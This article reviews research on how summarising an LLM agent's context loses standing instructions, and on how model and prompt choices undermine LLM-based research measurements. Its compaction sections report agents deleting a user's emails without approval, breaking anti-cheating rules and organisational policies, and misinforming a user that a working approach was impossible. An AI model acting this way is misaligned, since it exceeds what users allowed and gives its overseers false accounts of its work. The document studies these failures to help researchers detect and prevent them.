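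In Wang and colleagues' tests, models summarised contexts of 100,000 tokens in between about 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token contexts were nearly the same length, so a longer history leaves less room in the summary for each detail.

### Why the next question matters

The model writes the summary before anyone knows what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues base their theory on this fact. Let X be the information in the history and q the next question. A condenser C turns X into a message of at most B bits, and an interpreter I answers the question from that message alone:

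answer = I(C(X), q)

With an LLM, the condenser is the call that writes the summary and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

The theorem links this to a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice knows X and Bob knows q. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob can't ask for more. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error rate of at most ε. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest possible summary has exactly this length.

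1. Take any compaction method, and let Alice run its condenser and Bob its interpreter. Bob has the same message and question as the interpreter, so he gives the same answer and makes the same errors.
2. Any strategy for Alice and Bob also works as a compaction method, with Alice's part as the condenser and Bob's as the interpreter. The message length and the errors again stay the same.
3. If a method makes random choices, let Alice and Bob share the same coin flips. The first two steps then hold for every outcome of the flips, and so for the average.
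4. Whatever one side can achieve with B bits, the other can too, so the two minimum lengths are equal.

The proof is short because the two problems are nearly identical by definition. It is useful because known results about communication now apply to summaries. For example, an agent might record which software packages a project uses and later have to say whether any of them appears on a list of packages with security flaws. To answer correctly for every possible list, it needs a summary about as large as the full record.

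The theorem concerns only the amount of information. It doesn't guarantee that an LLM can write or read the most efficient summary, and it covers only a single compaction.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues applied the theory to membership questions (whether an item was in a recorded set). A Bloom filter stores such a set compactly as a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, the program uses fixed formulas to pick several positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks whether all of that item's bits are 1. Recorded items always pass, but an unrecorded item passes only if other items happen to have set all of its bits, which is a false positive.

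A Bloom filter for N items with a false-positive rate of ε needs about 1.44 N log₂(1/ε) bits, at most 1.44 times the theoretical minimum. For 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is

1.44 × 15,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 143,500 bits

or about 18 kilobytes. This is less than ten bits per item, however long the items are.

The researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses that took up about 500,000 tokens. They told it that they would only ask whether particular addresses were on the list. After compaction they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. In three runs the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the full list stayed in the context, it was wrong only 2% of the time, so compaction caused the errors.

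The summaries were about 14 kilobits (1.8 kilobytes) long. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong on about a third of the questions. The summaries instead contained a general description of the list, which mentioned phishing pages and Canadian hockey, and an acknowledgement that later answers would be guesses.

This is an extreme test, as Tirmazi and colleagues acknowledge. Few users need to query a list of 15,000 addresses from memory, and it is unclear whether an LLM could read a Bloom filter placed in its context. We also can't infer much from the result about how short rules are lost. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" is only seven words and would fit even in a 400-token summary, so lack of space does not fully explain the loss of such a rule.

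### Standing instructions that disappear

Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, which are standing instructions about how a task may be done. Their first experiment imitates an incident in February 2026, when the agent OpenClaw started deleting a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, an agent running gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

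The agent deleted emails without approval in 0 of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason for the remaining deletions is that a summary could also misstate the task. One published summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam.

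A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the agent would have failed anyway as the session went on. *Governance Decay* (2026) includes a more direct control. Agents never broke a policy that was visible in the full context, but broke it in 30% of cases after one compaction. For one GLM model, the researchers edited the summary by hand. The model broke the policy in 60% of cases when the summary omitted the policy, and in none when the researchers restored it. The uncompacted context in this control was only 5,900 tokens long, so it doesn't show how the model would behave with a very long history.

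Wang and colleagues measured how often summaries drop side constraints. They wrote 15 such constraints and added each to the first user message of long contexts from three sources. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. The table shows the percentage of constraints retained.

| Model writing the summary | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
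| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 17% average retention includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens, and both retained almost nothing. The four combinations with open-weight models average 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4-mini average 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini had to summarise contexts more than twice as long. Wang and colleagues didn't test any flagship commercial model as a summariser, so the 17% is a poor estimate for the best current agents.

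The chat results are also unusually low, perhaps because each chat context joined about 128 separate conversations. A model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though it began "For the rest of this session". But retention was poor with real instructions too. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems.

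Summaries were more likely to keep constraints that appeared later in the session. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, summaries of tool-use sessions kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Explicitly asking for all standing constraints also improved retention. In chat, adding two sentences to Anthropic's prompt raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

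A long history can weaken these instructions even before compaction. Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose between two actions, one of which violated the constraint. It chose the permitted action 46–51% of the time when nobody had stated the constraint, 59–71% when the constraint was somewhere in the full history, and at least 93% when it came right after the summary. With the two sets of GPT-5.4-mini summaries that kept most constraints, the model chose the permitted action 86–88% of the time. A good summary may make a model more likely to follow a constraint than the full history does, though these summaries came from different, longer contexts.

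### Why benchmark scores barely move

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that take hours, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, yet neither its scores nor those of Claude Opus 4.6 measurably changed. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000.

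These comparisons covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting, so the study could have missed moderate effects. On a third benchmark, in which agents train small models, scores varied too much to support any conclusion.

Salle and colleagues also compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold. The table shows their effect on reproducing papers.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
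|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool results | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Also save the full history to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning before summarising | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Have the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | No clear drop | 0.43 | 0.18 |

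No method reliably beat the default summary, and a method that was harmless for one model could lower another's score by up to 20 points. Anyone who changes the model in a pipeline should therefore retest the compaction method. Training may improve the summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), models whose training included writing summaries produced longer and more detailed ones, and their agents repeated less of their earlier exploration.

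The file result is surprising, because an agent with the full history on disk can in principle recover anything the summary left out. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster with each summary if the original text is gone, and stay flat if the agent can retrieve it. Salle and colleagues' scores give this little support. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, even without the file. GPT-5.3-Codex declined from about eight compactions onwards, but the file didn't help.

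### Rules lost over ten summaries

The summaries also lost rules against cheating, which the scores did not show. The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three such rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appeared only once, in the first user message, but the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

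If every summary independently dropped a third of the remaining rules, the share left after ten would be

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%. With the unrounded rate of 0.92 in 3, it would be 2.6%. The tenth summaries actually contained about 36% of the rules. The losses are therefore not independent events with the same probability each time.

Differences between models explain much of this. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. If half of all runs lost 3% of their remaining rules at each summary and the other half lost 58%, the average loss at the first summary would be about 30%, close to the real figure. Yet 37% of the rules would survive ten summaries, nearly all of them in the runs that lost 3% each time.

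*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced entries from one summary to the next and found that 90% of those that carried over were exact copies. A rule that is already a clear entry in a summary may therefore be safer than one the model must pick out of a long history.

The mix of models probably also explains part of the rise from one missing rule to two. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus 4.6, so they produced most of the tenth summaries, and they also dropped the most rules.

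A rule's absence from a summary doesn't prove that the agent broke it. In the runs with cheating, the agent began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead explain the missing rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

They also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. An LLM extracted 269 constraints that the users had given before a compaction, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

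The gap between 81% and Wang and colleagues' 17% has several likely causes. The summaries came from different models, and many of the users' constraints described the product itself, so a summary of the work would naturally mention them. Salle and colleagues also used a looser standard, counting a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction.

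### Progress in files and rules in conversation

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk. If a summary omits a function the agent has written, the agent can find it by opening the file, but it can't recover a rule such as "don't use the internet" this way because the file doesn't record it. A summariser that concentrates on what the agent needs to continue will also favour the next task over a prohibition, because the work can go on without the prohibition.

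Rules that a model learned in training don't depend on the summary. In *Governance Decay*, compaction raised violations of an organisation's own policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of safety norms the models already followed by only 6 points.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of saved work. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs and stopped a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent resumed from that summary, with its files intact and only as many actions left as the successful run had used.

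On average the agents completed 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. Compaction didn't cause all the failures. An agent that solves a task three times may still fail the fourth time, and any run that needed more actions than the original counted as a failure. The summaries were also unusually short, because real agents usually compact much longer histories. For programming tasks stopped at the 25% mark, a tenth of the history was only about 230 tokens.

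The timing of compaction had opposite effects on web search and programming. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last two columns are for agents that received neither the history nor a summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, saved files only | Programming, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
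| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so a later compaction puts more of them at risk. But a programming agent has saved more of its work to files by then. At the 75% mark, the saved files alone were enough for 71.9% of the tasks, and the summary added 14 points. At the 25% mark, the summary didn't help.

Suppose an agent is assigning occupation codes when its context is summarised. The codes it has already written to a file survive, but a rule that the team gave only in conversation, such as "use 'Other' only if no category fits", may not. If the rule is lost halfway through, the file will look complete, but the later codes will follow a different standard.

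### Summaries that reverse a decision

A summary can also be wrong about what it keeps. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Chen and colleagues examined failed runs and found that summaries had presented a guess as an established fact in 57% of the runs that failed early and 46% of those that used up their actions. They also found that agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary had left out critical information. They list missing information, distorted progress and poor use of the information that was kept as possible causes of failure, but could not fully separate the three.

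*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) includes a case study of one such reversal. A user had asked for an extension that would remove unwanted line breaks from text copied out of a terminal. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to attach the extension to the program's own copy function, but its context was compacted before it had written the code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

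Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before that compaction and changed only the compaction method. Without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in 15 of 15 runs. With Pi's default summary it did so in 13 of 35, and with pi-vcc, which shortens the record by fixed rules, in 12 of 35. It carried out the plan in 24 of 35 runs with the researchers' own method, which kept the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word and let the agent look up the rest.

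The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the model that writes the summary. Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that the approach could not work, although the agent had already concluded that it could. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding. With Qwen, however, the claim had no clear link to the outcome, because several agents rechecked the code and rejected the claim.

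The effect was stronger with GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of the researchers' method that could not retrieve the earlier reasoning.

Woolford and Suzuki registered their hypotheses in advance, and scorers who didn't know which method they were judging agreed on every run of the main comparison. But the study covers one decision in one session, and their own method won. They also chose the session because compaction had derailed it. The original run had used pi-vcc, so this choice may have put that method at a disadvantage.

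## When a changed pipeline invalidates research findings

Whether a change in a pipeline invalidates a finding depends on which results the researcher compares. If a pipeline codes too many survey responses as "Other" by the same margin every quarter, it overstates the size of the category but may still show the right trend. If it starts doing so only in the fourth quarter, the trend is wrong too.

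### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

Reliability is the extent to which a measuring procedure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the extent to which the results support the conclusions people draw from them, including that the procedure measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, but its readings aren't valid as weights.

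*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) treats reliability as necessary for interpreting LLM classifications, but reliability isn't sufficient. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models labelled lyrics several times, and each model's labels matched across its own runs more closely than they matched other models' labels. If two models consistently give the same song different labels, at most one can be right. Testing validity therefore requires evidence from outside the pipeline. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), for example, examines whether an LLM's scores measure the same quantity as an established survey measure.

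Measurement invariance means that the relation between true and measured values is the same in all the periods or groups that a researcher compares. For a pipeline that assigns labels, it requires

P(label | true category, period) = P(label | true category)

The pipeline may make mistakes, but its error rates must be the same in each period. Otherwise, a difference between two results could come from a real change in what is being studied or from a change in the pipeline.

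### How a small change creates a false trend

Suppose a pipeline flags survey responses that mention a work injury, and 10% of responses really do. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of the other responses that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. If π is the true share, the measured share is

m = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

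which gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5%. If specificity then falls to 90%, the measured share becomes 0.09 + 0.09 = 18%. Reported injuries have risen by a third, although nothing has changed in the world. The pipeline's overall accuracy has fallen only from 94.5% to 90%.

A larger sample makes this worse. With 1,000 independent responses in each period, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the false rise of 4.5 points is already statistically significant. With 10,000 responses in each, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the false trend looks almost certain to be real.

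A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true share:

π = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 10% in both periods if the researcher uses each period's own specificity. With the old value of 95%, the estimate for the second period is 15.3%, so measuring the error rates only at the start of a project is not enough.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found such differences in practice in *Chasing Shadows*. They rebuilt a hate-speech detector whose original paper named its model only as "GPT-4", and ran three OpenAI models on the same tweets. The specificities and flagged shares below follow from their reported accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that 37.5% of the tweets were hateful.

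| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tweets flagged as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 93% | 35% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 99% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 95% | 26% |

A researcher who surveyed the same material twice, first with gpt-4-0613 and then with gpt-4-0125-preview, would have found less than half as much hate speech the second time. The comparison probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update, because the table covers GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which are different products. But two snapshots of a single product, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also differed. Attempts to make the model reveal a secret succeeded 4.6% of the time with one and 16.1% with the other.

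A tweet insulting someone for being unvaccinated shows how the hate-speech results differed. The oldest model classified it as hate based on identity. GPT-4.1 also recognised the insult, but didn't count it as hate because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Both readings are defensible, but they use different definitions of hate speech, so the two sets of labels don't measure quite the same thing.

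### The argument that the instrument changes during use

A model update happens outside the pipeline. Webb makes the bolder claim that using an LLM pipeline also changes it, whereas taking a reading with a thermometer doesn't change what counts as a degree. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The instrument includes the context as well as the model's weights.
2. The context changes as the pipeline works, because it accumulates answers, decisions and summaries.
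3. A different context can lead to a different label for the same item.
4. A comparison between early and late results assumes that the pipeline labels items in the same way throughout.
5. A pipeline whose context has changed may therefore not support the comparison, even if its code and configuration are the same.

The definition of the instrument is a choice, but a sensible one, because researchers who test a pipeline before using it always test it with some context. Experiments have also shown that earlier verdicts, outdated values and compaction can change a model's answers, though by very different amounts.

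The change in error rates may be too small to matter. In the injury example, a fall of half a percentage point in specificity would raise the measured share by only 0.45 points, which wouldn't matter in most surveys. A comparison across a long run still needs checking, but whether it fails depends on how much the error rates moved.

### State Fidelity Validity

Webb (2026) turns this argument into a framework called State Fidelity Validity. The term means the degree to which a pipeline preserves its accumulated decisions, terminology, methods and interim findings, so that a conclusion at any step rests on what actually happened in earlier steps. The framework lists five ways the state can go wrong, called threats, and five properties to check, called sub-dimensions.

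| Threat | What happens | Example | Sub-dimension to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | A term changes without anyone redefining it | "Household income" becomes "family earnings" | Terminological consistency |
| False state injection | The model refers to a decision that nobody made | A supposed agreement to exclude some records | State provenance: can each output be traced to a real earlier step? |
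| Compression distortion | Compaction drops or alters part of a decision | A summary omits "excluding imputed records" | Compression fidelity |
| State supersession failure | An outdated value still affects the output | The model applies a rule that the user has corrected | State coherence: does the state contradict itself? |
| State discontinuity | A new session lacks information from an earlier one | A handover document omits a decision about methods | Session continuity |

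State coherence applies to all five threats, so supersession failure is the only one without a check of its own.

Webb also links each threat to one of four traditional kinds of validity. Semantic drift threatens construct validity (whether a study measures the intended concept). False state injection and supersession failure threaten internal validity (whether its causal conclusions are justified). Compression distortion threatens statistical conclusion validity (whether its statistical inferences are sound), and state discontinuity threatens external validity (whether its findings generalise). These links are loose. For example, if state discontinuity leaves a new session without the rule for when to use "Other", the meaning of that category changes, which is at least as much a problem of construct validity as of external validity.

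The framework is useful as a checklist, but two of its larger claims go too far. Webb calls state fidelity a precondition for every other kind of validity, and concludes that no validity claim is defensible once a pipeline's history is corrupted. These claims fit poorly with a definition based on degree. If a summary lost the reason for a rule but kept the rule, the work would be harder to audit, but every code could still be correct.

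Webb also describes state degradation as a failure of validity rather than reliability, because a pipeline can reproduce the same corrupted history every time. That is true if the researcher repeats the whole run in the same order. But if the researcher shuffles the items, or enters the same item early and late in the run, the drift shows up as inconsistent labels, which is a reliability failure.

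Good state fidelity also does not guarantee valid results. If a model update caused the growth of "Other" in Webb's survey example, the trend would be false even if the pipeline's stored decisions and terminology were all intact. Webb covers such cases by treating an outdated choice of model as a form of supersession failure, but this fits poorly with the framework's definition of the instrument, which assumes fixed weights.

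There appears to be no independent test of the framework. Experiments on compaction and outdated values document some of the threats under other names. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) tests a related idea, whether the evidence reaching each stage of a pipeline is good enough for that stage's task. Webb reports "pipeline fidelity" of 91.2% for a system using fixed database look-ups and 74.6% for one that retrieved text by similarity, but this compares retrieval methods using Webb's own system. A direct test would score many pipelines on the five sub-dimensions and check whether low scores predict wrong findings.

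### Is the model a fixed function?

A critic could reply that the instrument doesn't change. The weights stay the same during a run, so the model is a fixed function f, and only its input varies.

But a researcher needs to know how the pipeline turns an item into a label. With instructions s and history hₜ, that relation is

gₜ(x) = f(s, hₜ, x)

If the history changes, gₜ can change even though f doesn't. Similarly, a kitchen scale with a bowl left on it still works as before, but it gives the wrong weight for flour.

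The objection does point to an advantage of LLM pipelines. A researcher who has saved every context can rerun item 500 with the context that item 1 had and see whether the label changes. Nobody can restore a human coder's earlier state of mind. The advantage disappears if the provider has replaced or retired the model, because the researcher can no longer run the same function f.

### Don't human coders and surveys change too?

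Human coding isn't stable either. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out that coders change their standards over time and let their impression of one quality affect their rating of another. In surveys, earlier questions influence the answers to later ones, so using the same questionnaire doesn't guarantee a consistent measurement.

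LLMs show similar order effects. Camuffo and colleagues had models rate one business venture on ten criteria, repeating the ratings 30 times for each order of the criteria. Changing the order shifted the ratings of the venture's team by about 12 points out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini and 4 for GPT-5. Webb therefore overstates the contrast between stable traditional instruments and changing LLM pipelines.

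The best reply is that drift partly averages out across several coders, but not when a single model does all the labeling. Suppose ten coders share the work, and each coder's standards drift independently with variance τ². The drift in their average has variance τ²/10. If one model with one prompt labels everything, the variance remains τ², however many items there are. The reduction from using ten coders is smaller in practice, because they can share a misreading of the codebook and so their errors are never fully independent.

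When an LLM is the judge, ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the choice of model and prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested such intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value less often as the sample grew, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to it.

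The objection shows that LLM pipelines aren't uniquely unfit for measurement. They need the same kinds of checks as human coders, and a researcher shouldn't count repeated answers from one model as the opinions of several coders.

### What if every item gets a fresh context?

This objection holds for pipelines that keep no history. Using such a pipeline doesn't change it, so most of the threats in Webb's framework don't apply.

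Changes from outside remain possible, but a finding may also depend on the researcher's initial choice of one prompt and one model from many reasonable options. Three recent experiments measure this effect by varying the prompt or the model. They don't measure a history that builds up during a run, so they are evidence about the choice of prompt or model, not about drift.

### How far the labels move

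Camuffo and colleagues asked LLMs which of the same two business descriptions was better, usually 20 times per condition. They report that small design choices can shift the probability that a model chooses a given description by 12 to 85 percentage points.

| What changed | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Role: founder instead of environmental activist | 85 |
| Role: investor instead of environmental activist | 69 |
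| Role: investor instead of founder | 16 |
| Question: "better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | 13 |
| Endorsement by a famous investor instead of an unknown person | 13 |
| Paraphrases of the same question | 3 to 28 |

Only the paraphrases clearly preserve the prompt's meaning, so their range of 3 to 28 points is the relevant measure of prompt sensitivity. The largest figures don't measure it, because an activist and a founder may reasonably judge a business differently. "Better written" is also a different question from "more likely to succeed". The 3 to 28 point range comes from one pair of texts, and a pair with an obvious winner would probably have produced smaller shifts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) likewise found that equivalent prompts gave different labels on tasks that call for interpretation.

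The results also varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first description every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. The other four models chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol that treats each combination of prompt and model as a separate coder:

1. Define the concept, and describe each category or point on the scale with concrete examples.
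2. Write at least three paraphrases of the question, randomise the order of the options and use a neutral role.
3. Run each paraphrase repeatedly, if possible on two unrelated models.
4. Combine the labels by majority vote. If agreement is low, use a method that gives more weight to the more reliable coders.
5. Report how well the prompts and models agreed, along with the exact model versions and settings.

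Assigning a single label to an item takes at least 30 calls, from three prompts with ten runs each. A survey with 1,000 responses would need at least 30,000 calls. The recommended version takes 120 to 200 calls per item. Voting reduces variation between prompts and between runs, but it can't remove an error that all the prompts and models share.

### How often the conclusions change

A changed label matters to a researcher only if it affects the finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often that happens. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how someone configured the LLM, deliberately or not.

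They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the political position of sentences in party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran every test with the human labels and again with the LLM labels, and counted three kinds of error:

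- Type I: the LLM labels show a significant difference, but the human labels don't.
- Type II: the human labels show a significant difference, but the LLM labels don't.
- Type S: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

The overall risk is

Risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2

Dividing by two gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's error rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so its risk was about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, and drawing conclusions at random gave 62.5%.

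The 31% figure includes wrong conclusions from small differences, such as a p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred well away from it. The study treated the human labels as error-free after removing texts on which annotators disagreed, so disagreement among people doesn't count as error. An analysis of only 1,000 human labels still had about a 20% risk of a wrong conclusion. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

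High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some configurations reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93% but still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. As the injury example shows, even a few errors can create a false difference between groups if the error rates differ. If specificity is 95% for one party's manifestos and 90% for another's, a category that makes up 10% of both will appear to make up 13.5% of one and 18% of the other.

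Baumann and colleagues also conclude that prompt design has little influence, because it accounts for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model explains. This doesn't show that paraphrasing is harmless, because the model explains only 15% of the total variance and covers only whether a prompt includes examples and how detailed it is. When a better prompt helps by raising accuracy, they also count that benefit as an effect of accuracy.

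Someone who chose a model and prompt for each hypothesis to get the result they wanted could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

Other reanalyses show that the choice of model affects findings. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) had eight models score student writing from a published experiment, and the estimated effect of the teaching method ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 depending on the model. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a comparison across fourteen published studies in which changing the model often altered the estimates and sometimes changed whether they were statistically significant.

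### Stable answers that disagree

Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a different prompt would change the result. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline statistical evidence that their activity differed between tumours and lymph nodes. The models had to choose the 20 genes most likely to show a real difference. Each of two prompts gave highly stable lists over ten runs, but the two prompts' lists could differ.

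Riasat compared them with the Jaccard index, the number of shared genes divided by the number of different genes across both lists:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. For lists of 20 genes, this means the two prompts' lists had 17, 3 and 20 genes in common, respectively.

The result is weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than it looks. One prompt's instructions were to consider both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence, while the other's were to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that followed both sets of instructions might well produce different lists, and Claude's identical lists could mean it ignored the change.

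The study's other tests more directly support its main point that stable answers can be wrong. In one, no gene in the table met the required significance threshold, but Claude listed genes anyway. In another, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. A failure this complete could also mean the table never reached the model properly. In either case, ten matching answers would not have alerted the researcher to the problem.

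### What published papers leave out

Unless a paper reports which model and prompt the researchers used, readers can't consider whether different ones would have changed a finding. In a review that appeared at the 2026 security conference NDSS, Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on LLMs and security published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common problems, and every paper had at least one.

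The most common problem was that papers did not identify the model precisely, for example by naming its snapshot. This affected 53 papers (74%) throughout and another 9 in part, and none of the papers discussed it. Prompt sensitivity was a definite, partial or likely problem in 23 papers, usually because they used the same prompt for every model or a prompt that was too vague for the task. In 24 papers, the input was, or probably was, too long for the model's context window, so part of it was cut off.

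The reviewers judged the papers by their text and didn't rerun all 72 studies, so these figures don't show how many findings are wrong. But if another team repeated one of the 53 studies and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed.

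## Managing what the model sees

A researcher can decide almost everything that goes into a model's context, but can't stop the provider from changing the model. Practices for managing context range from sending each item alone to summarising a conversation that has grown too long. Most of them remove text, and so risk removing something the task needs.

### One item per context

Starting a fresh context for each item keeps earlier verdicts from affecting later ones. Temkit recommends this when a single wrong verdict would have serious consequences, but describes it as the more expensive option.

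For a long run, the opposite is usually true. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of 500 survey responses takes 100, including its code. With a fresh context for each response, the model reads

500 × (2,000 + 100) = 1.05 million tokens

In a single conversation, the application resends the whole history every time, so the total is

500 × 2,000 + 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 13.5 million tokens

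Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper, and this can include instructions shared across separate calls. Putting 20 responses into one message saves tokens, but the responses then share a context again.

A pipeline meant to start each call with a fresh context can accidentally keep earlier messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes conversation objects, which store messages and tool outputs under a permanent identifier and can carry them "across sessions, devices, or jobs". If a program passes the same identifier with every survey response, it runs one long conversation, even though its code appears to send one response at a time.

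Fresh contexts fail when one item depends on another. A response such as "same job as last year" can't be coded on its own, so the pipeline has to look up last year's response and include it in the item. It should include the respondent's words but not last year's code, which could bias the new one. Researchers who want borderline cases treated alike can add a few worked examples to the instructions, so that the model sees the same examples with every item.

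### When items must share a conversation

Temkit advises mixing items with different expected answers if a pipeline must process many items in one conversation. However, mixing did not remove the bias in Temkit's test of sequential judging. The average shift from the models' fresh-context answers was larger in the mixed order (standardised effect −0.46) than when the items ran from good to bad (−0.07).

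Mixing by expected answer also requires knowing the answers. A survey team doesn't know them, but it can shuffle the responses at random. If the team codes four quarters of a survey in date order, drift during the run is impossible to tell apart from a real trend. Shuffling the responses from all four quarters together makes any drift affect each quarter about equally, so it is unlikely to look like a trend.

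Temkit also suggests, as a compromise, giving fresh contexts only to the items the model is unsure about, since their verdicts shift most. This requires access to token probabilities, and Temkit did not test it.

### Restating the requirements

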